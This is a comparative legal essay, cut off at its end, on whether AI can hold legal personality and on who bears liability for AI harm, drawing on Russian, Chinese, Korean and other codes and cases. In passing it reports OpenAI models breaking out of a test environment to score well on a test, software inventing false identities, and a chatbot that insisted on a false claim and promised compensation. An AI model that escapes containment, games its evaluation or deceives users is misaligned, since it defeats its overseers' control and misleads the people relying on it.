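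The table shows separately whether each document denies AI legal personality and whether it bars people from passing responsibility to AI, because several documents do only one of these.

| Country or group | Document | Year | Legal force | Who is responsible | How it denies AI standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Ethics standards | 2020 | Voluntary | Developers, providers, users | Expressly, but only for AI that is not sentient |
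| South Korea | AI Basic Act | 2025, in force 2026 | Binding | Businesses, for high-impact AI | By silence |
| South Korea | Ethics principles | 2026 | Voluntary | AI actors | Silent on personality; notes tell users not to shift responsibility to AI |
| Kazakhstan | AI law | 2025 | Binding | Everyone involved, by role | By silence; AI is an object |
| Vietnam | AI law | 2025, in force 2026 | Binding | Developers, providers, deployers, users | Silent on personality; expressly bars AI from replacing human responsibility |
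| Brazil | AI bill | 2023, Senate text 2024 | None yet | Developers, distributors, deployers | By silence |
| Post-Soviet states | Draft model law | Discussed in 2025 | Optional model | Unsettled | By treating AI as a technology, on Tereschenko and Tokolov's reading |
| United Arab Emirates | AI charter | 2024 | Voluntary | People and organisations | By silence |

### Do traditions change the answer?

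Religious and regional traditions seem to change the reasons given for AI's status more than the status itself. Islamic law, for example, imposes duties on a *mukallaf*, a sane adult who can understand what God requires, and a jurist could easily conclude that software does not qualify. But Islamic law also has the *waqf*, a charitable endowment that holds property for a purpose. Many modern jurists treat the *waqf* as a legal person, so it could be a starting point for someone who wanted to give a robot its own fund.

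The tradition therefore contains arguments for both sides, but Muslim-majority states have not needed either. Kazakhstan's law gives no religious reasons. The Riyadh Charter, launched in 2024 by Saudi Arabia's data authority and the Islamic world's counterpart to UNESCO, ties AI ethics to Islamic values. This affects what AI should be used for, which is a separate question from the machine's status.

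Vietnam also draws on tradition. In March 2026, its science ministry issued a national ethics framework for AI in public administration and services. According to the Supreme People's Procuracy of Vietnam, designers must follow Vietnamese social ethics and cultural identity, and people must keep control over every decision and action of the system. The cultural requirement limits what the system may produce, much as Russia's "traditional values" do, while the rule on human control is not distinctively Vietnamese.

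Vietnam's definition of AI may have come from abroad. It describes AI as the electronic execution of human intellectual capabilities, including learning, reasoning, perception, judgment and the understanding of language. South Korea's earlier law lists the same five abilities in the same order. Governments read each other's laws, and nearly all of them have also adopted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Some of their agreement is probably copying, so it is weaker evidence than it first appears that the world's traditions agree about machines.

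### What companies gain from calling AI a partner

Companies have to sell their machines, so they have more reason than legislatures to make them sound likeable. The Japanese technology company Fujitsu has used the phrase "collaborative, human centric AI" since 2015, when it gathered its AI products under one brand. In March 2019 it added five ethical promises, the Fujitsu Group AI Commitment.

Nakata, Araki and colleagues (2020) explain the thinking behind it in *Initiatives for AI Ethics*. They compare AI to nurses who care for patients. The Japanese Nursing Association describes ethics as the general rules for living in society, and the paper adapts this to describe AI ethics as the "rules that AI must follow in collaborating with humans". Taken literally, this gives the machine duties and treats it as a professional colleague.

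The comparison fails when something goes wrong. A nurse who gives the wrong drug can explain herself, feel remorse and lose her licence. Fujitsu's AI can do none of this, and the Commitment does not claim that it can. Its promises bind officers and employees who work on AI, and humans always have the right to make the final decision. Nakata and colleagues list customers, people in general, society, shareholders and employees as those to whom Fujitsu has obligations, but they do not include the AI itself.

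They are also frank about the commercial benefits. They expected other buyers to follow Canada's government, which in 2018 had begun requiring AI suppliers to show how they put ethics into practice. They say that publishing suitable guidelines itself benefits shareholders. The word "collaborative" distinguishes the brand, and the promise about final decisions reassures customers who worry about losing control.

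Fujitsu's principles also give reason to be wary of cultural explanations. The Japanese company talks of partnership with machines, but it based its principles on the framework of AI4People, a European forum it worked with. That framework adds explicability to four principles from biomedical ethics, which were designed for doctors and patients. Fujitsu did not draw on the Japanese ideas that the chair of the AI researchers' ethics committee cited, such as friendly cartoon robots and countless gods.

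Tencent, the Chinese games and social media company, combines similar elements. Under its 2018 principles, AI should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. A 2019 report from its research institute described a future of "human-machine symbiosis" in which individuals would be freer and happier. Symbiosis suggests that both organisms benefit, but the report discusses only human happiness. The wording let Tencent present its products as part of a good life at a time when it was promoting the slogan "tech for good" and facing criticism over children's gaming.

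Chinese companies' joint pledges use much drier language. In a draft pledge circulated in 2019, the country's AI industry alliance asked members to build systems that people could supervise and promptly take over. It also asked for clear responsibilities at each stage, so that people could quickly identify who was responsible after an accident, and suggested insurance to spread the risk. In December 2024 seventeen companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed the alliance's safety commitments, which cover areas such as safety teams, testing, data security and transparency. These commitments resemble the promises that Western developers had already made to their own governments, which is useful to firms that want foreign customers and partners to trust them.

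In 2021 the Russian bank Sber published principles that promise controllable, transparent, reliable, responsible and unbiased AI. Sber had little need to present AI as a companion. It was about to help write and run Russia's national code, itself largely an industry document. Principles that resembled a regulator's requirements gave the bank a head start, because it would already have written procedures to meet such requirements if the state later made them binding.

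Kakao, which runs South Korea's most popular messaging app, issued its charter in 2018, before the country had national standards. *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*, a Korean news report on the 2020 standards, mentions the charter as an example of companies having to set their own rules. The charter's provision on the "independence" of algorithms requires Kakao to stop anyone from tampering with them for their own ends. South Korean internet portals were facing accusations of manipulating their news rankings at the time, so Kakao had reason to make this promise. The provision protects readers and Kakao's reputation rather than giving the algorithms rights of their own.

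None of these companies raises the question of its AI's welfare. By contrast, Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models leaves open whether they have moral status.

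## Why do the codes refuse the machine standing, and are the reasons good?

Ethics codes seldom explain why a machine cannot hold rights or bear responsibility. Lawyers, judges and officials supply the reasons, and Russians have argued the question in detail. They object that a machine has no will or interests of its own, that it owns nothing, that its makers would use it to avoid responsibility, and that people take it for a person only because of the words they use to describe it. These objections make a good case against giving today's AI legal personality, but they do not prove that legal personality for AI is impossible or settle whether people could wrong a machine.

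### Will and interests

The Moscow lawyer Gennady Uvarkin (2026) develops the argument from will in *Автономия лица и автономность систем искусственного интеллекта*. In outline, it runs:

1. Only something with a will and interests of its own can be a subject of law.
2. An AI system has neither, because it carries out tasks that people set for it.
3. So an AI system cannot be a subject of law.

Valery Zorkin, who chairs Russia's Constitutional Court, took the same view in a 2024 lecture that Uvarkin quotes. Zorkin said that legal doctrine has always tied the idea of a person to will and interest, and that without them AI cannot be called a subject. In a later lecture, *Валерий Зорькин - о тернистом пути цивилизации права*, Zorkin (2026) called law the normative form of human freedom and listed a final loss of control over artificial superintelligence among the dangers of the digital age.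 This warning is compatible with his denial that AI is a subject, because people can lose control of something that has no will, such as a fire.

Uvarkin relies on a distinction between two Russian words that English translates as "autonomy". He follows Kant in understanding *avtonomiya*, which belongs to persons, as the will's ability to give itself its own law. Someone who has it can examine her motives, prefer some to others, and disobey an order while knowing the consequences for her. *Avtonomnost* belongs to machines and means working without outside control once switched on. A robot vacuum cleaner that maps a flat and returns to its charger has a good deal of *avtonomnost* but no *avtonomiya*.

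He applies this to two Facebook chatbots that negotiated with each other in 2017 and, as he tells it, invented their own language. They improved their tactics but never questioned the task, and he thinks only a refusal to negotiate would have shown autonomy. He describes trading robots as "bound hand and foot", because each follows a built-in strategy and a person can switch it off or insist on approving every trade.

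These examples are old, and so are some of his claims about what models can do. He submitted the article in December 2024, and the journal accepted it in January 2026. He suggests that AI differs from humans mainly in that it cannot produce a new result that does not follow from its training. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, grows exponentially with the problem's size. The refutation came with a computer-checked proof, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation the same month, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, and an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. If the method followed from the model's training, it did so in the sense that a mathematician's proof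 follows from her education.

He also holds that language models cannot, in principle, create anything new in art, and asks whether an AI system could have come up with Malevich's *Black Square*. This claim is harder to test. But hardly any humans have founded an artistic movement, and the law still recognises those who haven't.

His view of where a machine's goals come from has held up better. The two OpenAI models that broke out of their test environment in 2026 were clearly not completely constrained, but they seem to have escaped to do well on the test they had been given. Chatbots also refuse requests every day, which looks like the sign of autonomy he asks for. He could reply that developers trained them to refuse, but parents also train children to refuse things, so he needs a way to tell a trained habit from a will.

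He comes closest to offering one in his answer to the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who denies that humans have free will. According to Uvarkin, biology and circumstance may explain simple behaviour but not complex acts, such as choosing how to spend an evening or sacrificing one's life. This argument does not separate people from machines, because nobody can fully explain a large model's complex behaviour either.

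His conclusion doesn't depend much on these details. He accepts that AI already exceeds humans in computing and analysis, but he thinks ability is irrelevant. The weaker part of his argument is the premise that a subject of law needs a will. Alexander Rybin (2025), a postgraduate at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, gives a counterexample in *Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligence in the Light of the Concepts of Roman Law*. An adult whom a court has declared legally incapable may depend entirely on a guardian but is still a subject of law. Such a person does have interests, so a defender of the argument could drop the requirement of a will and keep the requirement of interests, but then the contrast between two kinds of autonomy would no longer settle the question.

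The obvious objection to Uvarkin's argument is that companies are already legal persons. He replies that a company acts through its directors and other bodies, so what the law calls its will always comes from human beings. He concludes that companies offer no precedent for a legal person with no humans in it. This is in some tension with the rest of his case, since he accepts companies because their will comes from people but rejects chatbots because their goals do. He can resolve this by saying that people make a company's actual decisions, while nobody makes a chatbot's. That difference is real, but it will shrink as boards leave more of their decisions to AI.

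His better point about companies is practical. Lawmakers create legal persons to serve a purpose, and he can find no purpose for an "electronic agent" that a company could not already serve.

Several people who deny AI standing because it has no will leave open the possibility that it could acquire one. Uvarkin quotes another Russian jurist, Sergei Sarbash, who wrote that robots with free will and their own interests would be a new subject of civil law. Vladislav Gruzdev, in *Искусственный интеллект в системе юридических понятий*, likewise accepts that AI could hypothetically acquire a will and with it legal personality. Uvarkin concedes that an AI with a will is theoretically possible but says that creating one would not serve human society, which shifts his argument from what machines are to what people should build. Zykov (2024) gives a more permanent reason in *Проблема субъектности искусственного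 интеллекта*: human social behaviour grows out of having a body, which AI lacks. However, companies have legal personality without having bodies.

The argument is strongest in criminal law, where punishment normally requires a guilty mind. Vadim Fedorov, Russia's deputy justice minister, said in June 2026 that AI cannot commit a crime because it has no consciousness, will or legal personality, as RIA Novosti reported in *ИИ не может быть субъектом преступления, заявил замглавы Минюста*. The lack of legal personality is a poor reason for the law not to grant it. The lack of consciousness and will is a good reason, because punishment is supposed to matter to the offender and nobody has shown that a fine or a prison sentence would matter to a model.

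### Property

Evgeny Sukhanov (2026), a civil lawyer at Moscow State University, thinks the debate about will misses the point. In *A Draft Law on Artificial Intelligence and Civil Law Issues of Digitalization* he calls attempts to make AI a new subject of civil law absurd, and praises the government's draft for avoiding them. He argues from money:

1. Anyone who takes part in civil-law relations must be able to answer for the results with their own property.
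2. AI has no property.
3. So AI cannot have civil legal personality, "in principle".

He again uses companies to support this. Founders transfer some of their own property to the company, so that creditors have real assets, such as a bank account, to claim against even if the company itself is "virtual". In return, the founders do not normally have to pay the company's debts themselves.

But AI lacks property only because the law does not let it own any. A company owns nothing before it exists in law, and a legislature could give a registered AI system a fund in the same way, as the Russian robot-agent draft of 2016 would have done. "In principle" is therefore too strong. An infant with no savings still has legal personality, because what matters is the ability to own things, and the law would be granting AI that ability.

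Sukhanov's argument is stronger if he means that legal personality without assets would be useless to creditors. If a software agent orders goods and cannot pay, the supplier gains nothing from being allowed to sue it.

Roman law offers a way to provide a fund without granting legal personality. A master could set aside money, the *peculium*, that a slave used to do business but did not own. Slaves ran estates and captained merchant ships. When they incurred debts, Rybin explains, the creditor sued the master, whose liability was limited to the value of the fund. A modern legislature could let a firm set up a similar fund for its purchasing software, which would legally remain a thing.

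Such a fund would also limit what the firm could lose, which raises the suspicion that Sukhanov and Uvarkin share about the whole idea.

### Somebody else to blame

Sukhanov suspects that companies that develop or use AI want to shift onto it their own liability for its unpredictable results. Uvarkin agrees that an electronic agent would merely free the people who really caused the harm. Their argument can be put like this:

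1. The people who build and run AI systems should pay for the harm the systems do, because they can prevent it.
2. If a system were a legal person, it would pay instead of them.
3. They would then have less reason to be careful, and victims might get nothing.
4. So the law should not make AI a legal person.

The suspicion about motives has some basis, since the man who commissioned the robot-agent draft invested in robotics. It does not apply to academics who favour legal personality and have no commercial interest in robots. A proposal can also be sound even if its supporters stand to gain from it.

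The usual reply is to require a minimum fund or insurance. If every diagnostic AI system had to hold a fund of 50 million roubles, it could easily cover the 5 million owed to a patient whose tumour it missed. But if a faulty update made the same system miss a tumour in each of 400 hospitals, the patients would be owed 2 billion roubles, and the fund would cover only 2.5% of that. A human doctor's mistakes are spread over a career, while a model can make the same mistake in every hospital that uses it on the same day. A minimum fund large enough for such cases would keep most smaller firms out of the market.

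Insurance handles this better, because an insurer can pool the risks of many systems. Experts at a conference in Kazan proposed making it compulsory for owners of AI systems, according to the legal information company Garant's *Эксперты предлагают ввести обязательное страхование для владельцев систем ИИ*. Insurance could also preserve some incentive to take care, if insurers charged more for systems with a bad record or refused to cover badly tested ones. But a new model has no record. Insurers also tend to exclude or cap the largest losses, so even with compulsory cover, somebody else would have to pay for the worst disasters.

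The Kazan proposal would insure the *owners*. Car insurance works the same way, and it has not required making cars legal persons. Insurance is a good answer to the worry that victims will go unpaid, but it removes one of the main reasons for making the machine a legal person.

A legislature could also let the victim sue both the machine's fund and the people behind it. The evasion argument assumes that the system would pay *instead of* its makers, so it is good against legal personality that replaces human liability but has little force against personality that adds to it. However, adding legal personality to human liability would achieve little beyond what a compulsory fund would.

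The objection that electronic persons would shield their makers from liability could also be made against companies, which shield their shareholders. A developer can already put a risky system into a subsidiary with hardly any money. Anyone who raises the objection therefore has to explain why the law allows companies. The best answer is probably that limited liability encourages people to invest in useful businesses, and that AI firms already have it, so they do not need another layer of protection.

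People can also escape responsibility when the law fails to assign it, and refusing to make AI a person does not fill that gap. Elena Butaeva (2026), a lawyer at the Baltic Federal University, complains in *Эксперт: Закон об ИИ признает, что искусственный интеллект может быть лучше человека* that Russia's narrowed AI law leaves out users. She thinks the rights and duties of owners, developers and users all need defining.

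### Misleading words

Sukhanov complains that non-specialists who hear "artificial intelligence" notice "intelligence" and forget "artificial". He thinks even the government's draft law takes talk of "training" AI literally. Uvarkin would rather call AI a "system of algorithmic computation". He argues that words such as "think" and "create" describe what the system produces, not how it produces it, and that a chat window designed to feel like a conversation strengthens the illusion that the system thinks. On this view, people first describe the machine in human terms, then conclude from that description that it resembles a human, and finally ask what rights it should have.

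Some legal writing deserves this criticism. Rybin quotes a definition by two Russian scholars, Igor Ponkin and Alena Redkina, that includes "a certain subjecthood" among the features of AI. Anyone who starts from that definition has already assumed that AI is partly a subject. Rybin rejects the definition as overloaded, but he makes a similar mistake. Russia's national AI strategy defines AI as technology that can *imitate* human cognitive functions, and he reads this as partial recognition that AI has the features of a subject. But imitating a function is not obviously the same as having it, and the strategy does not grant AI any status by defining it.

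As a general argument, however, this one is limited. It explains why people might believe in machine minds even if there were none, but a belief held for a bad reason can still be true. For example, a child who believes crows are clever because she saw a clever one in a cartoon is still right. The argument also does not apply to people who want to treat AI like a company, since they do not claim that it thinks or feels.

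Plain mechanical words can also mislead. A lawmaker who hears "program" may picture a spreadsheet and be unprepared for software that invents false identities to achieve a goal. Calling such a system a tool is accurate about who is responsible for it, but a poor guide to what it may do.

### The best case for a limited status

The Russian debate has never been entirely one-sided. Gadis Gadzhiev was a judge of the Constitutional Court when he and Elena Voinikanis examined whether a robot can be a subject of law in *Может ли робот быть субъектом права?* (2018). Some later scholars propose a status between person and thing, which avoids the argument from will. In *Робот (система искусственного интеллекта) как субъект (квазисубъект) права*, Channov (2022) distinguishes a full subject of law, which always has free will, from a quasi-subject, which need not have it. Filipova and Koroteev (2023),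 in *Будущее искусственного интеллекта*, do not favour full legal personality. But, as Rybin reports, they find it increasingly hard to justify treating AI purely as an object, and suggest a category of "electronic agents" that could perform certain legal acts.

Chinese scholars have made similar proposals, although China's codes did not adopt them. In 2017 Yuan Zeng argued that AI should have legal personality, but only a limited one, because it can bear only some of the consequences of its actions. The criminal lawyer Liu Xianquan went further for future machines that might act on a will of their own. He suggested punishing them by deleting their data, rewriting their programs or destroying them.

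Rybin builds on the jurist Vsevolod Durdenevsky's 1918 concept of "reduced subjects", such as minors, people without legal capacity, Roman slaves, unborn children and animals. He adds a more recent example, the New Zealand river that became a legal person in 2017. On this view, the law grants rights and duties where they are useful, rather than discovering who is a person, and it has often granted them to beings that could not use them without help.

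One can make a stronger case for legal standing than the objections so far suggest. Software agents increasingly choose suppliers and agree prices without a person reviewing the deal. The other side may not know whom the agent acts for or whether that party can pay. If the agent were listed in a public register and had its own money, the other side could check both before agreeing. The agent would not need a will for this, and the state could give it the power to make contracts and nothing else.

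But a register of agents *and their owners*, with compulsory insurance, would give the other side the same information and probably more money. The case for legal personality therefore depends on situations in which no owner exists. Suppose a bankrupt firm's trading agent keeps running on rented servers and pays the bills from its own earnings. A claimant would have nobody to sue. Even then, a court could be given the power to seize the agent's account directly, much as courts in some countries can hear a claim against a ship when its owner is out of reach, without giving the ship any rights. So Uvarkin's practical objection holds even in the strongest counterexample I can construct, though a legislature might still find a limited status neater.

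Some critics of the comparison with slavery object that Roman slaves really thought and felt, and others that it would be wrong to give any rational being a slave's status. Rybin replies that treating AI as an equal would lead to something like the medieval trials of animals, in which a defence lawyer might argue that the court had not properly summoned the accused. The example makes equal treatment look absurd, but it does not answer the second objection. If a machine had interests that slavery would harm, the absurdity of putting it on trial would not make enslaving it acceptable.

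### Whether people could wrong a machine

The property and evasion arguments concern only legal personality. A dog owns nothing and cannot compensate anyone it bites, but a cruel owner can still wrong it. In the same way, a machine that could suffer could be wronged even if it owned nothing and its maker wanted to avoid lawsuits.

The argument from will and interests looks more relevant, since something without interests cannot be a moral patient. But Uvarkin infers the lack of interests mainly from the fact that people set the machine's goals. People also breed and train sheepdogs for a purpose, and sheepdogs can still be hurt. Whether a machine has interests depends on whether it can have experiences, and the source of its goals does not settle that. The argument about misleading words is a useful warning that a chatbot's talk of feelings is weak evidence of feelings, but it does not show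 that the chatbot has none.

The law could protect machines in the way Uvarkin's own account says it protects animals, without anyone having to decide whether a machine is a subject of law. Russian legislation recognises that animals can feel emotions and physical suffering, and it bans cruelty and animal fights, but animals remain property. Uvarkin insists that these rules create duties for people without creating rights for animals, partly because a humane person ought to treat living creatures well.

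The philosophers Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is conscious, and they treat one chance in a thousand as enough. Similarly, a driver should slow down for a shape on the road that is probably a bag but might be a child. Sebo and Long hold that some AI systems will meet this standard by 2030, so people should start considering the moral standing of machines before they know whether any machine is conscious.

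Slowing down barely inconveniences the driver, though, and the argument is harder to apply where caution has serious drawbacks. Nobody knows what would be good or bad for a language model, so a well-meant rule might protect the wrong thing. A ban on deletion or intrusive testing could also make a dangerous system harder to control. These are good reasons to begin with measures that have few drawbacks, such as research into which features of a system would be signs of experience, but they don't justify ignoring the question.

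Most of the codes ignore the possibility of machine sentience. Even South Korea's 2020 standards, which excluded sentient machines from their scope, gave no instructions in case someone built one. The omission is understandable in documents written for banks and hospitals, whose loan models and scanners raise more urgent problems. But a developer who found signs of suffering in a model would have no duty under these codes to tell anybody.

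Drafters could change that and keep all of the tool view's rules on responsibility. For example, they could add a clause to Russia's code under which developers would report to the commission that administers the code any credible evidence that a system can suffer. The clause would apply to people, who would answer for breaking it. The machine would still have no duties, property or access to the courts, but the code would for the first time cover an interest that might be the machine's own.

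## Who pays when an AI system causes harm?

China, Russia and the European Union all treat AI as a tool, which means the machine never pays for the harm it causes. But this doesn't settle which person or company does pay, or on what terms. The rules these three have adopted or considered differ so much that a patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice could recover her whole loss under some and nothing under others.

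Who pays depends largely on whether the victim has to show that the defendant was careless. Under **fault-based liability**, the defendant pays only if they were careless, while under **strict liability** they pay either way. Suppose a haulier has serviced a lorry's brakes properly, but they fail without warning and the lorry crushes a parked car. The haulier would owe the car's owner the full value of the car under strict liability, but nothing under fault-based liability.

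### The campus that did not exist

The fullest account of the leading Chinese case is Song Duoyun and Wu Yong'an's (2026) *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉*, a report for the newspaper of China's courts. A man surnamed Liang signed up for a general-purpose chatbot in March 2025. On 29 June he asked it about applying to a university, and it described a campus that did not exist. He corrected and scolded it, but it still said the campus was real and promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. When he showed it the admissions information from the university's website, it said it had been wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court.

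He took this advice but asked for only 9,999 yuan. He argued that the company behind the chatbot had misled him and that the chatbot had promised compensation. The court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

Accounts differ on when the court dismissed the case. Ivy Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), an analysis by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates it to December 2025 and cites a notice of 29 December in which the court announced that the judgment had taken effect. The earlier date must be right. Parties in China normally have 15 days to appeal after they receive a judgment, so the court had probably decided the case by mid-December. The January date may come from press coverage, much of which appeared that month.

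### Whose promise was it?

The court held that AI is not a civil subject under Chinese law, so the chatbot could not make a binding promise of its own. Liang could still have won if the promise had counted as the company's. The court gave four reasons why it did not:

- Something that is not a civil subject cannot act as the company's messenger, agent or representative.
- The company had not used the model as a tool for forming or conveying its own intentions.
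- Neither common expectations nor business practice made it reasonable to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever told users it would stand by what the AI generated.

The court thus called the model a tool but still found that nobody had made the promise. This is a problem for the usual defence of the tool view, that a person or company is always responsible for what the machine does.

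The reasoning is narrower than it looks, though. A shop that sets up a chatbot to quote prices or approve refunds is using it to convey the shop's intentions, and customers can reasonably expect the shop to honour the refund. A court could follow the Hangzhou ruling and still hold that shop to what its chatbot promised. The ruling better fits a case that Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* mentions, in which an AI offered a security guard 100,000 yuan to sign his poetry with its company and proposed a date for the signing, although the company presumably did not publish poetry.

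### Why the court required fault

Liang's other argument was that the false information had harmed him. Here the court had to choose between fault-based liability, the general rule in Article 1165 of China's Civil Code, and the strict liability that applies to defective products. It chose fault because it regarded generative AI as a service and not a product. As Song and Wu report, it had four reasons:

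1. A chatbot has no single, specific use, and no workable quality standard exists against which an inspector could check it.
2. The information it generates is not usually highly dangerous.
3. The provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control what the model will generate.
4. Strict liability could burden providers too heavily and hold back the industry.

The reason about quality standards is sound for a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. It is weaker for a system with one job, since an inspector can test software that reads chest scans against scans with known diagnoses. The last reason is openly about industrial policy. Xiao Wan, a presiding judge at the court, commented that heavy strict liability this early could discourage innovation, whereas a fault rule lets courts adjust the standard of care as the technology changes.

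The choice of liability rule may have made little difference to Liang himself. He said the false answer had made him miss a chance to apply and waste time and money, but he produced no evidence of any loss, and the court found that the answer had not materially affected his decision about where to apply. Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but the claimant must still prove harm and its cause, so Liang would probably have lost under either rule. The case is therefore weak evidence of how a Chinese court would treat somebody with a serious injury.

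### Three duties for the provider

A fault rule needs a standard of care. The court set out three duties and held that their content should change with the technology.

The strictest duty concerns content that the law prohibits, which providers must review closely. Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, reads this as a duty to achieve a result, so that a provider is at fault as soon as its system generates illegal content. If he is right, the rule for such content is close to strict liability, even though the court describes the whole scheme as fault-based.

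Providers must also warn users that the AI can be wrong, put the notice where people will see it and, when the stakes are high, give a clear warning at the moment it matters. The court accepted the company's notices on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window. CTILS describes the duty to give high-stakes warnings more narrowly, as covering professional questions that involve the safety of people or property. That would explain why the general notices were enough, although one could argue that choosing a university is important enough to need a specific warning.

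The provider's remaining duty is to make the service reasonably reliable, though not always accurate. It must use technical measures that are common in the industry and at least match the market average. The provider in Liang's case used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up relevant documents before it answers, and had completed the state's required security assessment. The court noted that services in health care, psychological counselling and emotional companionship must meet higher technical requirements, but it did not need to decide what those are.

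The market average is a convenient standard for a judge, who can compare one company with its competitors, but it gives victims little protection if the whole industry is careless. A claimant would also struggle to prove that a company fell below the average, because the company holds the evidence about testing and known errors.

As a partial remedy, Zhu Xiaofeng (2026) proposes in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* that courts presume fault when AI generates false information about a person and the defendant is legally a processor of personal information. The company would then have to prove that it took care. Other defendants would remain under ordinary fault liability. This would help a teacher if a chatbot invented a criminal record for them, but not someone in Liang's position, because the false information in that case was about a campus.

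Even a claimant who proves fault may not recover much. Xu Wei (2025) argues in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* that when false content violates personality rights, such as the right to reputation, providers should not have to pay for downstream losses, damages should be modest and compensation for distress should be rare. His reasons are that the provider is merely negligent and that a private chat usually reaches few people. He would instead have the provider send a correction to the users who saw the falsehood. That is a sensible extra remedy, because a chatbot's provider can often find those users, while a victim of gossip usually can't find everyone who heard it. But a correction doesn't replace the teacher's salary if she has already lost her job.

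### When Chinese courts have made AI companies pay

*China Trends and Developments* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) summarises copyright cases in which Chinese courts held AI companies liable. These rulings came before the judgment against Liang and don't revise it, but they show that an AI company can lose in court.

In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a platform to pay 10,000 yuan for generating pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. It held the platform directly liable because the system had generated the pictures autonomously in response to users' requests. In December 2024 an appeal court in Hangzhou ordered a different platform to pay 30,000 yuan. Its users had trained small add-on models to draw Ultraman, and the court held that the platform should have known this and had failed to take effective measures. In November 2025 a Shanghai court cleared a platform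 that had a complaints procedure and copyright terms in its user agreement, and held only the user liable.

The Guangzhou ruling is the hardest to reconcile with Liang's case. In both cases, a system produced its output without a person choosing the words or lines. The Guangzhou court treated this autonomy as a reason to hold the company directly liable, since no user had drawn the pictures, while the court in Liang's case treated the company's lack of control as a reason to require proof of fault. The subject matter explains some of this difference, because copyright law protects a specific right, while Liang claimed a purely financial loss. But neither court could have reached its decision just from the premise that AI is a tool.

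Li and colleagues think the later cases have settled on fault-based liability, holding platforms directly liable only if they supply infringing training data, directly control what the system generates or collude with users. Ivy Liang's practical lesson for companies is that courts expect more from those that have more control over a system and benefit more from it commercially.

### Article 11 of Russia's draft law

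Russia tried to settle liability in a statute. On 18 March 2026 the digital ministry published a draft AI law that covered the whole market, and Article 11 divided liability among the developer of a model, the operator of a system, the owner of a service and the user. Each would have answered in proportion to their fault. KKMP's *Минцифры представило законопроект о регулировании искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the conditions:

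- **Developers, operators and service owners** would pay if they knew or should have known that the AI could produce the unlawful result. They would escape if they had taken exhaustive measures to prevent it and had obeyed the law.
- **Users** would pay if they had brought about the result deliberately or broken the terms of use.
- **Operators and users** would owe nothing for harm that resulted from force majeure, the victim's own intent, hidden defects or unlawful acts of others that they could not have foreseen and prevented.

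The law firm BGP Litigation calls this "chain" liability in *Закон об ИИ в России* (2026), meaning that each party is liable for the stage it could influence. The principle is fair, but the draft would have been difficult to apply.

One difficulty is deciding what a developer "should have known". Every developer of a large language model knows that it will sometimes give false medical advice. If this general knowledge is enough, nearly all developers meet the condition, and whether they pay depends only on whether their measures were exhaustive. If a victim has to show that the developer could have predicted the particular error, hardly any developer will pay.

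The draft was also unclear about proof. It referred to *sledstvennye deystviya*, "investigative actions", a term from criminal procedure. KKMP reads the provision as making companies liable unless such an investigation proves the opposite, while Sukhanov, the Moscow civil lawyer, reads it as requiring an investigation to prove that the company knew. A patient with a claim against a clinic would want to know which reading was right and who was supposed to investigate.

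The operator's right to recover money from the developer was also flawed, because it would have mattered mainly when some other rule, such as consumer law, had made the operator pay. An operator that had compensated a victim could claim the money back if the harm came solely from defects that existed when it received the system and that it could not have discovered with reasonable care. But hidden defects also released the operator from liability to the victim, so an operator that qualified for repayment would usually not have had to pay in the first place.

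### AI as a source of increased danger

Sukhanov objected to the whole approach, arguing that AI is a **source of increased danger**, the Civil Code's category for hazardous things whose owner is strictly liable for the harm they cause. Examples in Article 1079 include vehicles, high-voltage electricity and explosives. The owner can normally avoid liability only by proving force majeure or that the victim intended the harm.

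The argument runs as follows:

1. In guidance from 2010, Russia's Supreme Court tied the category to activity that makes harm more likely because people cannot fully control it.
2. People cannot fully control AI.
3. So whoever lawfully possesses an AI system should pay for the harm it causes, even if the harm was an accident.

He adds that the draft law itself required people to take account of the risk that AI would harm life, health and property. He would apply the rule to operators and service owners and, under certain conditions, to developers.

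He also objects to dividing liability by degrees of fault. Under Article 1080 of the Code, people who jointly cause harm are jointly liable, so the victim can demand the full amount from any one of them. Whoever pays must then recover the others' shares. The draft would have made the victim collect each share separately and lose the share of any company that was bankrupt.

Sukhanov and the Hangzhou court both start from the premise that people cannot fully control AI, but they reach opposite conclusions. The court thinks a provider should not automatically pay for its model's answers when it cannot foresee or control them, while Sukhanov thinks it should pay for that very reason. The court has a point that liability cannot make a company prevent errors that it cannot prevent. But the company can still decide where to use the system, or whether to release it, and strict liability gives it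 a reason to consider those decisions. When an accident was unavoidable, it also seems fairer for the business that profits from the system to bear the loss than for a bystander.

Sukhanov's argument is weaker when he applies this to AI in general, which includes both driverless lorries and spelling checkers. A pedestrian can do little about a lorry that makes a mistake at a junction, while the user of a translation program can often check the result, and a bad translation rarely hurts anybody. The Supreme Court's test, as he quotes it, is about how dangerous an activity is, so Russian courts could apply Article 1079 to a lorry or a surgical robot without declaring all software hazardous.

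His example from transport is more convincing. Russian law presumes that a carrier is at fault if it loses or damages cargo, and a business that breaks a contract generally pays even if it was not careless. Replacing the driver with software does not change either rule. He complains that Article 11 did not take these rules into account, although its heading referred to consistency with existing legislation.

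### How liability dropped out of the law

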